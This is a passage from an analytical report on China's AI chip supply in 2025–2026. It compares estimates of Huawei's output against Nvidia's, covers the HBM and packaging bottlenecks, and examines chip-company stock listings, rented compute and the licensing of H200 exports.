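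It also gives Huawei a good reason to accept a weaker chip. At these yields, a wafer supplies more than three times as many working pairs of the smaller dies. Each pair does about two-thirds as many calculations, so Huawei gets roughly twice the computing power from the same wafer.

Chinese companies can pay for more wafers of the present quality. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The study puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But Chinese companies can't buy EUV machines, and making their own will take time. Chinese engineers have reportedly built partial prototypes, according to CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). In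 July 2026, Chinese contacts told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that a usable machine was about five years away (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

Sinolytics' *Chinese GPU industry* describes reports that central coordination gives Huawei priority for advanced capacity over companies such as Cambricon, so wafers may not go to the highest bidder.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited China's chip supply more than SMIC did. To make HBM, a manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes through memory dies, fills them with metal to carry signals, grinds the dies thin and stacks them. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make 97 percent of the world's supply, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was three to four years behind them.

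A chip needs all its parts, so output depends on whichever part is scarcest. Each Ascend 910C takes two calculating dies and eight stacks of HBM:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8).

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that China could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks of HBM, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. On those estimates, doubling SMIC's capacity would not have increased the number of finished 910Cs, because HBM was the limit.

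Huawei built its AI chips in 2025 largely from foreign parts. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for it, in violation of export controls. Chinese companies had also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They bought 7 million of those stacks from Samsung in the month between the announcement and enforcement of American controls on HBM at the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026.

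The price of memory doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Epoch AI values smuggled HBM at $15 a gigabyte, so the 144 gigabytes in a full-size 950DT would cost about $2,200. Epoch AI guesses that the chip sells for about $20,000. At that price, Huawei could probably cover its costs even if memory were several times more expensive than estimated.

CXMT makes a lot of ordinary memory but can't quickly switch to HBM. In 2025 it had capacity for more than 250,000 wafers a month, but at the end of the year it was using only about 5,000 for HBM. SemiAnalysis expects that number to reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. To increase production that much, CXMT needs equipment for making holes through the memory chips and stacking them, some of which is under export controls, and enough practice to raise its yields. According to AI Frontiers, one analysis found that CXMT had probably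 stockpiled enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027.

The third national chip fund has put $2 billion into CXMT, so state money did reach this bottleneck, but it takes time to increase supply. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of work on a memory wafer and a finished AI chip, even when the factory is already running. So the billions that Zhipu and MiniMax raised in July 2026 could hardly have increased that year's chip output.

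The 70-fold gap in memory that Fist described to Tobin was a forecast for 2026, down from the 3,090-fold gap that IFP gave for 2025, when China made almost no HBM.

### Packaging

The last step places the dies and memory side by side on a piece of silicon with very fine wiring. A mistake here ruins working parts, and estimates of how often this happens are rough. AI Frontiers assumes that 70 percent of packaged chips work, and Epoch AI assumes 80 percent.

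Analysts disagree about how much packaging limits chip supply. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists it with advanced manufacturing and HBM as "severely constrained". Epoch AI considers it one of China's strengths, because companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience and can still buy many of the tools abroad. Packaging probably limited supply less than memory did in 2026, because there was so little HBM to package.

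Packaging will matter more for later chips. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950, while Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20 percent more transistors in the same area. Most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Packaging may be the production step where extra money helps most.

### Number against quality

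Whether Huawei can make up for weaker chips with larger numbers of them is a matter of multiplication, since total computing power is the number of chips times the power of each. McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These percentages come from a deliberately generous scenario:

| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's number as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei chips needed to match one Nvidia chip |
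|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% | About 4 |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% | About 7 |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% | About 20 |

The last column follows from McGuire's rounded percentages. Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 but still falls further behind, because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire's median case halves Huawei's numbers, which puts its share at under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

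Linking chips together doesn't overcome the shortage. Huawei's new Atlas 950 system uses 8,192 chips, and even in the generous scenario there would be enough for only about 600 such systems by 2027. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) cites estimates that Huawei's clusters use two to four times as much energy for the same work, although China is better placed than most countries to supply that energy.

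Epoch AI's newer and more detailed estimate for 2026 is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the same computing power as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's the same as 23 million. By this estimate, Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. The breakdown by memory is calculated from Epoch AI's chip numbers and the published speed of each chip, so its total differs slightly from Epoch AI's.

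| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 | 1.6% |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 | 1.4% |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.5% |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 | 3.8% |

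Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. The table puts that share at about half a percent in 2026. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support just under a million H100s' worth of chips, slightly more than Huawei's total output in 2026. But the 1 percent figure somewhat understates what China can do alone, because it leaves out the 950PR. With that chip included, Chinese memory supports chips with about 2.2 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

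Tobin reported Fist's 2 percent as a share of the number of chips, but it almost certainly refers to computing power. IFP's study, which Fist co-wrote, measures computing power in units of Nvidia's B300, a top chip of 2025. It forecast that in 2026 Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s and American companies 6.89 million, which puts Huawei at 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American total.

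That range now looks low. IFP counts five 910Cs as one B300. At that rate, and allowing for the weaker 950, Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips would equal about 230,000 B300s, or 3.3 percent of IFP's total for the United States.

### How Chinese companies could supply 41 percent of their own market

The research company IDC counted about 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, of which Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million, or 41 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Huawei alone sold about 812,000.

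This is consistent with McGuire's 5 percent, because both count almost the same number of Huawei chips but compare it with different totals. McGuire's generous scenario puts the number at 800,000 for 2025. Those chips made up a fifth of the AI chips sold in China, where export controls keep out Nvidia's best products. They equaled 18 percent of Nvidia's worldwide output by number of chips and 5 percent by computing power.

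IDC also counts weak and strong chips equally. It puts Nvidia's sales in China at 2.2 million, which would be nearly half of the 4.5 million AI chips Nvidia is thought to have sold worldwide that year. Nvidia is unlikely to have sold so many of its main AI chips in China while the US and Chinese governments were both restricting them, so IDC's count probably includes cheaper cards that the worldwide figure leaves out.

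IDC's 41 percent measures who sold the chips, and chips sold under a Chinese brand aren't necessarily made in China. By October 2025, every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, according to IFP.

IDC's count does show a gap in the other estimates, though. McGuire and Epoch AI cover only Huawei, and other Chinese companies sold about 838,000 chips in 2025, slightly more than Huawei did. IFP had relied on an estimate from the research firm Bernstein that they made half as many. Even if their chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, which is a generous assumption, Chinese chips would have had only about 10 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, instead of 5 percent.

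### How the forecasts have held up

Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely, sometimes within a few months:

| Source | Published | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 (all Chinese companies) | None given |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 without foreign HBM |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
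| McGuire, generous case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| IDC | April 2026 | 812,000 | None given |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The Commerce Department's figure for all of China was a quarter of what Huawei alone later sold. McGuire's extreme case for 2025 turned out to be right. McGuire called it double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had published almost the same number three months earlier. Some of the differences between estimates come from confusion over units. The projections for 2025 and 2026 in a Bloomberg report, reproduced by IEEE ComSoc, include dies that Huawei held in stock, and each 910C uses two dies.

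Patel and colleagues forecast Huawei's chip output correctly for 2025 but much too low for 2026, though their forecast of the bottleneck, the supply of Chinese HBM, has held up well. They expected that supply to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI now puts the number at 240,000. The rest of Huawei's 1.5 million chips came from leftover foreign memory, some smuggling and, above all, a chip that uses ordinary memory instead of HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered ordinary memory and judged it unsuitable for leading models, but the chip that uses it made up half of Huawei's output for the year. Chip supply did limit Huawei, but less rigidly than a calculation from one scarce part would suggest.

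The more recent estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's expansion from SemiAnalysis, and the Huawei volumes in its database of chip sales combine other analysts' estimates, according to the database's notes. Epoch AI also calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative.

Several of these authors want strict export controls. McGuire argues in a subtitle for keeping the controls, IFP opposed the sale of a new Nvidia chip to China, and Patel and colleagues urged tighter enforcement. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, used both McGuire's and IFP's figures to argue for new restrictions before a US Senate committee. Supporters of the controls have an interest in showing that the controls work, and low Chinese output is their best evidence. Nvidia has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen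 Huang, has said that China is "right behind us", which makes a ban on sales look pointless.

This is a reason to check the numbers. IFP's range and McGuire's median case were both too low, but McGuire led with the generous case. Epoch AI uses a larger number of chips than IFP's range or McGuire's median case implies, and still finds that Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of its range of uncertainty. Errors as large as those seen so far would not close that gap.

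### Living with the shortage

Another reply is that the production figures are correct but matter less than claimed. After visiting an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin and colleagues described the scarcity of computing power as "a managed condition" that Chinese developers had reorganised their work around. The developers still rated Huawei's chips about two generations behind, and trained their most advanced models mainly on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad. Chinese AI companies could therefore be less limited than Chinese chip factories, even if the factories were badly limited.

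Chinese chips have also taken much of the home market. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that they would reach nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. But their share can rise just because imports stop, and buyers were still short of chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's target of 750,000 of its 950PR chips would probably not meet demand, and that their price had risen by about 20 percent.

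Prices should rise when buyers have more money to spend on a fixed supply, but a 20 percent rise is modest for a severe shortage. Either buyers were less desperate than the output figures suggest, or price did not determine who got the chips, as would happen if reports of central allocation are right.

Goldman Sachs expected the capital spending of China's big cloud companies to stay roughly flat up to 2027, while American companies' spending would grow from seven times theirs to nine times. McGuire attributes the low Chinese spending to the shortage of chips. If that is right, Chinese companies' spending should jump whenever large numbers of chips become available.

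Some forecasters think this will happen soon. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that earlier worries about advanced chips had eased, and was aiming for more than 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Dates like this deserve some caution, because a government programme had already set a target of 70 percent for domestic chip supply by the end of 2025, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

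Bernstein expects China's supply of AI chips to exceed Chinese demand by 2028. This could happen even if Epoch AI is right about output, because a surplus depends on how many chips Chinese companies want and can afford, not on how many Nvidia makes. But according to Sinolytics, Chinese companies' average daily use of AI models rose from 10.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in the first half of 2025 to 37 trillion in the second half. Epoch AI's figures imply that the computing power Huawei can build with Chinese HBM will grow about eightfold between 2026 and 2028. Better software will reduce the computing power needed per token, but a surplus by 2028 is unlikely if use keeps growing at anything like its 2025 pace.

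## The view that the shortage attracts the money

If Chinese buyers will be short of AI chips until 2028 or later, any company that can supply them has customers waiting, and investors will pay a lot for a share in such a company. On this argument, the shortage attracted the money, so Tobin's two findings are consistent.

On this view, export controls take the strongest foreign seller out of the market, so cloud companies buy from Huawei or Cambricon instead. The Chinese sellers' revenue rises, and so do share prices. Other chip companies then list their shares, and some of the money they raise pays for new capacity, which in time eases the shortage. The evidence for this last step is much weaker than for the others.

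Many people in the industry accept the first part. TrendForce wrote that the curbs on Nvidia had created "unprecedented growth opportunities" for Chinese chipmakers. Seven of the top ten companies in the Hurun Report's 2025 ranking of Chinese AI companies specialised in AI chips, according to Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026). Rupert Hoogewerf, the Hurun Report's chairman, partly attributed this to tighter American restrictions.

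### Cambricon's revenue and share price

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer founded in 2016, is the best example. Its revenue rose 453 percent in 2025 to 6.5 billion yuan (about $930 million). It made its first annual profit, 2.1 billion yuan, after losing 456 million yuan the year before, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026). ByteDance became a major customer and used its chips to recommend advertisements and run the Doubao model, Caixin reported.

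Caixin's summary also says that Cambricon's revenue grew more than fortyfold in 2025 and that its shares gained over 400 percent. Neither figure is right for the full year. The fortyfold growth was in the first half, when revenue rose about 44-fold to 2.9 billion yuan, according to Fortune (2025). That implies revenue of only about 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024, so almost any large order would have produced a very high growth rate. The shares roughly doubled in 2025 and ended the year at 1,355.55 yuan, according to City News Service.

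Cambricon's revenue grew faster than its share price because investors had paid for much of the growth in advance. At the end of 2024 they valued the company at roughly 240 times that year's revenue, and a year later the ratio had fallen to about 88. The shares reached a record close of 1,699.96 yuan in April 2026, for a market value of 716.8 billion yuan ($105 billion) according to Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026).

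Export controls were only one cause of this growth. Fortune also credited the Chinese government's encouragement of domestic technology and the AI boom that followed DeepSeek's success. Cambricon's revenue multiplied while Nvidia, its main rival, was only partly shut out of China. By IDC's count, Nvidia still sold more than half of the AI chips there in 2025.

Cambricon's revenue rose 107 percent to 9.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and its profit was 3.7 billion. On 23 October the shares closed at 932.20 yuan, well below their June high. An investor who had held the shares since the end of 2025 still had slightly more than before, although the share price was 31 percent lower, because the company had issued new shares. Cambricon gave its shareholders 4.9 new shares for every ten they held in May, according to 寒武纪's *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), the company's quarterly report. Each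 old share had therefore become 1.49 shares, together worth 1,389 yuan.

### The listings

Four other designers of AI chips went to the stock market within about six weeks. CXMT, the memory manufacturer, followed in July 2026.

| Company | Listing | Amount raised | First-day rise | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Shanghai, December 2025 | 8.0 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) | 425% | Loss of 1.0 billion yuan in 2025 |
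| MetaX | Shanghai, December 2025 | About 3.5 billion yuan ($0.5 billion) | 693% | Forecast profit of 0.6 to 0.7 billion yuan for January to September 2026 |
| Biren | Hong Kong, January 2026 | HK$5.6 billion ($0.7 billion) | 76% | Loss of 1.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | Hong Kong, January 2026 | HK$3.7 billion ($0.5 billion) sought | – | – |
| CXMT | Shanghai, July 2026 | 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) | 466% | Profit of 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 |

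Investors were paying for years of fast growth. Moore Threads, whose founder used to run Nvidia's business in China, sold shares at a price that valued it at 123 times its 2024 revenue, according to RTHK (2025). The shares then rose 425% on their first day, which took the valuation to about 650 times revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Challenger Moore Threads Jumps 425% in China Debut* (2025) called this the biggest first-day rise for a major Shanghai or Shenzhen listing since reforms in 2019. Revenue more than tripled in 2025, to 1.5 billion yuan, according to GMT8 Press' *Revenue surged by 243.37%!* (2026), but the first-day valuation was still nearly 190 times that.

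After the first day of trading, investors who had bought Moore Threads and MetaX shares at the offer price had paper gains of about 58 billion yuan. A second listing would let Moore Threads raise cash at its higher share price. In August 2026, the company announced plans for one in Hong Kong and reported that first-half revenue had risen 147 percent, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

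Some of the enthusiasm came from a shortage of shares. Huawei earns far more from AI chips than any other Chinese company, but it isn't listed, so investors who wanted to bet on Chinese chips had to buy shares in a smaller company. Kenny Ng, a strategist at China Everbright Securities International, said Biren had "scarcity value" as the first listing of its kind in Hong Kong (Cha and Li, 2026, *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong*). That premium would shrink as more chip companies listed, even if chips stayed just as scarce.

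Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, was preparing to join them. It applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026, and in June it was aiming for a valuation of $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026) (the headline uses Singapore dollars). TrendForce reported that Kunlunxin's revenue passed 1 billion yuan ($140 million) in 2024 and that about 40 percent of its business came from customers other than Baidu.

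In the same report about the valuation, the news site The Information wrote that investors who wanted shares had been asked to buy chips worth three to seven times their investment. Someone putting $10 million into the listing would have had to order $30 million to $70 million of chips. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is true, it casts doubt on the idea that Chinese chipmakers have assured customers, because a company with enough buyers has no need to tie chip orders to its shares.

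### CXMT's profits from ordinary memory

CXMT raised three times as much as the four designers combined, but export controls explain little of its success. The growth of AI had caused a worldwide shortage of memory, which pushed up prices. CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 50.8 billion yuan, more than eight times that of a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). About 65 percent of that revenue was profit.

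Investors raised their valuation of the company accordingly. Private investors valued it at 158 billion yuan in 2025, Caixin reported. After its first day of trading, it was worth about 3.3 trillion yuan ($487 billion), more than any other company on the mainland market, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

The prospectus assigned 29.5 billion yuan of the proceeds to named projects: 13 billion for upgrading memory technology, 9 billion for research on the next generation and 7.5 billion for production lines. None of the projects was for HBM, the part that limited Huawei's output most. A manufacturer that keeps 65 percent of its revenue from ordinary memory has little reason to give up wafers for a product it's still learning to make. Investors were responding to a shortage of ordinary memory, which was more profitable to supply than the HBM that Chinese AI lacked.

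CXMT's expansion should still help AI chips a little, because Huawei's 950PR probably uses ordinary Chinese memory.

It also seems unlikely that CXMT was short of money. According to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026), the company forecast a profit of 66 billion to 75 billion yuan for the first half of 2026 alone. That is more than the listing raised. Chan of the Brookings Institution told Fortune that CXMT had difficulty expanding because of its supply chain.

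### What a dollar buys from Huawei and from Nvidia

Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei based the forecast on existing orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. DeepSeek had helped in April by releasing a version of its V4 model tuned for Huawei's chips. Even in 2025, Huawei's AI chip revenue was about eight times Cambricon's.

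Dividing the 2026 forecast by Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output, counted first in chips and then in H100s, gives a rough price for Chinese computing power:

$12 billion ÷ 1.5 million = $8,000 per chip

$12 billion ÷ 880,000 = about $13,600 per H100 of computing power.

The table compares this with Epoch AI's guess at the price of the Ascend 950DT. The two Nvidia prices are round numbers assumed for the example.

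| Chip | Price | Computing power, in H100s | Price per H100 of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, average for 2026 | $8,000 | 0.59 | $13,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $20,000 | 0.50 | $40,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | $30,000 | 1.0 | $30,000 |
| Nvidia, average for 2026 | $50,000 | 3.9 | $12,800 |

For a given amount of computing power, Huawei's average chip costs much less to buy than the H200 and about the same as the newer Nvidia chips that China can't import. This estimate of the average price is probably too low, because Huawei may keep some chips for its own data centres or sell them after the end of the year. If only a million reach paying customers in 2026, the average rises to about $20,000 for computing power equal to an H100's. The 950DT, which uses scarce memory, looks expensive in any comparison.

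The buyer also has to pay for electricity. If an H100, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, it uses about 49,000 kilowatt-hours over four years, which cost $3,900 at 8 cents each. If Huawei's clusters use three times as much energy for the same work, the middle of Bruegel's range, the electricity would cost about $11,800. Adding electricity to the purchase price gives $25,400 for Huawei's average chip and $33,900 for the H200 (assuming the H200 draws as much power as the H100).

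That comparison assumes that both chips sustain the same fraction of their official speed. Nvidia's chips probably sustain a higher fraction, because Nvidia's software is older and better. If Huawei's chips sustain half of Nvidia's fraction, the buyer needs twice as many, and the cost rises to about $39,000. Huawei's chips are cheaper than the H200 only if they sustain more than about 60 percent of Nvidia's fraction. Caixin reported that Chinese chips still lagged the H200 in performance for their cost, which suggests that many buyers were getting less than that or were paying more than Huawei's average price.

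The cloud companies pay the difference first, through bigger electricity bills, larger data centres and the engineers who adapt software to the new chips. They can pass some of it on by charging model companies more rent, and those companies can raise prices for their users, as Zhipu did. Part of what buyers pay becomes the chip designers' profit. Cambricon kept 39 of every 100 yuan of revenue as profit in the first nine months of 2026. That margin alone doesn't prove that export controls let Cambricon overcharge, because Nvidia also earns very high margins in markets where anyone may compete.

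Huawei seems to have raised its prices only modestly. If all the chips it sold in 2025 had been 910Cs, its customers would have paid about $12,200 per H100 of computing power. Some were probably older and weaker chips, which would put the 2025 price above that figure. On these estimates, the price of Huawei's computing power rose by 12 percent at most, less than the reported rise for the 950PR alone.

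### Designers competing for the same factories

The argument's obvious weakness is that chip designers don't make chips. The four that listed in December and January raised about $2.8 billion, and Biren said it would spend its share on research and development. Cambricon and its rivals send their designs to outside factories, so they and Huawei compete for the same advanced wafers and scarce memory.

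The danger is that new investment may raise the price of chips without increasing the supply. Suppose the factories can make one million AI chips a year, and designers have 10 billion yuan to spend on them, or 10,000 yuan a chip. If stock market listings give the designers another 5 billion yuan and the factories can't expand, the designers still get one million chips but may pay 15,000 yuan for each.

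Cambricon's accounts show the competition for capacity, but not the higher costs. Its stock of materials and chips grew from 8.2 billion yuan at the end of June to 11.7 billion at the end of September, more than its revenue for the first nine months of the year. It had paid suppliers 3.0 billion yuan in advance, and the bills it had promised to pay later had risen from 0.35 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 5.0 billion. According to *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 中国证券报, these figures showed that Cambricon was reserving suppliers' capacity on a large scale.

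But Cambricon also told investors that its gross margin was high and stable, according to *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* (郑, 2026). Either the factories had not raised their prices much, or Cambricon had passed the increase on to its customers.

Slow production explains part of the stockpile. Tom's Hardware reported a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the first work on the wafer to the finished product, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC. A designer that puts 1 billion yuan of new work into the factory every month therefore has about 8 billion yuan tied up in unfinished chips at any time, instead of 3 billion. Money from a listing can finance this unfinished work and let a small designer place large orders, though at a full factory those orders displace another designer's.

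Another possibility is that some of the chips were hard to sell. Customers' advance payments to Cambricon fell from 188 million to 141 million yuan between June and September, while the money they owed it for past deliveries more than quadrupled. Sellers of scarce goods can usually ask for payment up front. 卜 (2026), in *寒武纪上半年营收、净利双双翻倍*, had already warned in the summer that Cambricon might have to write down its inventory if demand changed. The accounts don't separate finished chips from unfinished ones, so they don't show which explanation matters more.

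Cambricon is planning for much higher output. It has set its staff a target of at least 100 billion yuan of revenue over 2026 to 2028. At its recent pace, its revenue will be about 13 billion in 2026, so it would need to average more than 43 billion in each of the next two years to meet the target. It can't more than triple its sales unless it takes factory capacity from its rivals or total capacity grows.

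### How soon new factories could help

SMIC aims to raise its output of advanced chips fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and Huawei is adding two plants, according to Tom's Hardware. CXMT is building two new plants and hopes to add a third, which should more than double its capacity to over 600,000 wafers a month, according to SiliconANGLE. So some of the money went where supply could increase, and CXMT's listing alone shifted the balance of stock market money from chip designers to manufacturers.

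The money arrived late, however. A large chip plant usually takes about two years to build and equip, and the first wafers then take months to become finished chips. If CXMT started a plant with the money it raised in July 2026, it would probably have little to sell from that plant before the second half of 2028. SMIC can move faster where it already has buildings and machines, but production takes eight months, so wafers it starts in May 2027 become Ascend chips in January 2028.

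This delay is a risk for investors as well as chip buyers. Someone who bought Moore Threads shares in December 2025 was betting that the shortage would last long enough for the company to grow enough to justify its share price. But the shortage also encourages every manufacturer to expand at once. Memory makers have often gone from shortage to glut this way, and Bernstein expects a surplus of AI chips in China by 2028. Investors could therefore lose money even if their investment eventually produces more chips, as supporters of this view expect.

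### What easier imports would do

If the shortage attracts the money, easier imports should drive it away. The first test, a mild one, came when President Trump allowed H200 sales to China. Biren's shares still soared on their debut only weeks later, and Cambricon reached its record close in April. Investors evidently expected few H200s to arrive, or thought demand was large enough for all the chipmakers.

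They were right about the H200s, at least at first. Tom's Hardware reported that by the spring Nvidia had orders from China but had not delivered any chips. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Bernstein had put it at 66 percent in 2024 and expected it to settle at around 8 percent. Both governments' policies thus protected Chinese chip designers, and a change of policy in Washington alone would not have removed that protection.

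If both governments opened the market, profits could fall quickly. Cambricon spends about 61 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales. If competition from Nvidia forced it to cut prices by a fifth, the same chips would bring in 80 yuan and leave a profit of 19 yuan instead of 39. In October 2026 investors valued Cambricon at about 118 times its annual profit, based on its first nine months. With the lower profit, the same share price would value it at more than 240 times annual profit.

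Moore Threads and Biren would be in more danger, since both were losing money in their last results before or soon after listing. Some sales would still be safe. 卜 attributed much of Cambricon's success to government policy and to customers replacing foreign technology with Chinese products, and those customers would have little reason to switch back.

Easier imports of memory and chipmaking machines would have the opposite effect. Foreign HBM would let Huawei finish more of the chips it can already design, and better machines would give every Chinese designer more wafers to compete for. The American ban on Nvidia's best chips brings these companies customers, but the bans on memory and machines limit how many they can serve.

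## The view that computing power can be rented, imported or saved

Chinese AI companies can train and run models on foreign-made chips. They still use Nvidia chips from earlier years, they can import some newer ones under licence, and until November 2026 no American rule capped how many they could rent in foreign data centres. They have also learned to do more with each chip. On this view, investors who bought into Zhipu and MiniMax in January 2026 were right not to judge the companies by the output of SMIC and CXMT, because a model company's prospects depend on the computing power it can use, regardless of where the chips are or who made them.

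### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors about renting

Both companies described their computing arrangements in their IPO prospectuses. MiniMax has no training cluster of its own and calls this a "light-asset" strategy, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Of the eight MiniMax cloud suppliers ChinaTalk describes, five are Chinese, two are based in Singapore, and one is incorporated in both China and Singapore. Zhipu bought computing hardware in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its five largest suppliers were all cloud providers. Every cloud supplier it disclosed was Chinese.

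Renting lets a small company start a large job without first building a data centre. At the end of 2025 an H200 cost about $4 an hour to rent, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026). The 100-billion-parameter model used as an example earlier would take one H200 about 720 years to train, so the rent for the training run would be

720 years × 8,760 hours × $4 = about $25 million.

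The money from Zhipu's listing would have covered that about 25 times, though developers also need computing power for experiments before the final run and for serving users after it. Renting gets expensive over longer periods: a year's rent for an H200 at the hourly rate is about $35,000, while IFP reports that Nvidia was offering the chip to Chinese buyers for about $27,000, excluding the server, building and electricity.

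But renting from a Chinese cloud company doesn't add to China's computing power. If Zhipu rents a thousand chips in Beijing, a thousand fewer are available to other customers. The prospectuses show how one company could grow quickly in a shortage, but the country as a whole gains only from chips that come from outside its own factories.

### Chips bought before 2026

Nvidia sold 2.2 million AI chips in China in 2025, according to IDC. IFP rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as Nvidia's H20. If all 2.2 million chips were about as powerful as an H20, their combined computing power equaled that of about 370,000 H100s. Chinese companies also had stockpiled A800s.

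Production figures for a single year leave out older chips, which were still in demand. Nvidia said in February 2026 that much of its six-year-old Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and A800, was sold out in the cloud, IFP reports. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that an H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier.

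### The H200, from permission to shipment

President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales could have added far more. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would advance China's computing power by at least two to three years. They would also give China more computing power that year than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Council: NVIDIA–Huawei AI Chip Gap Could Reach 17× by 2H27*. On Epoch AI's figures, that many chips would equal more than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

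The US Commerce Department put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It began to review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions it set. Applicants had to certify that the United States had enough supply, have the chips independently tested there, and check who would use them, including remotely. Exports could not exceed half of the volume shipped to customers in the United States, which IFP put at between 787,000 and one million H200s.

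IFP also estimated that one million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. That ratio looks too high because it relies on IFP's low forecast of Chinese output. On Epoch AI's figures, one million H200s would have only slightly more computing power than the chips Huawei makes that year.

By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. IFP compares the computing power of two million H200s to that of one company the size of OpenAI. At $27,000 per chip, the orders were worth about $54 billion, as much as Alibaba's three-year infrastructure programme. Some buyers had probably ordered more than they needed. CNAS describes how customers double-booked orders during the COVID-19 chip shortage, and Chinese companies had the same reason to do so.

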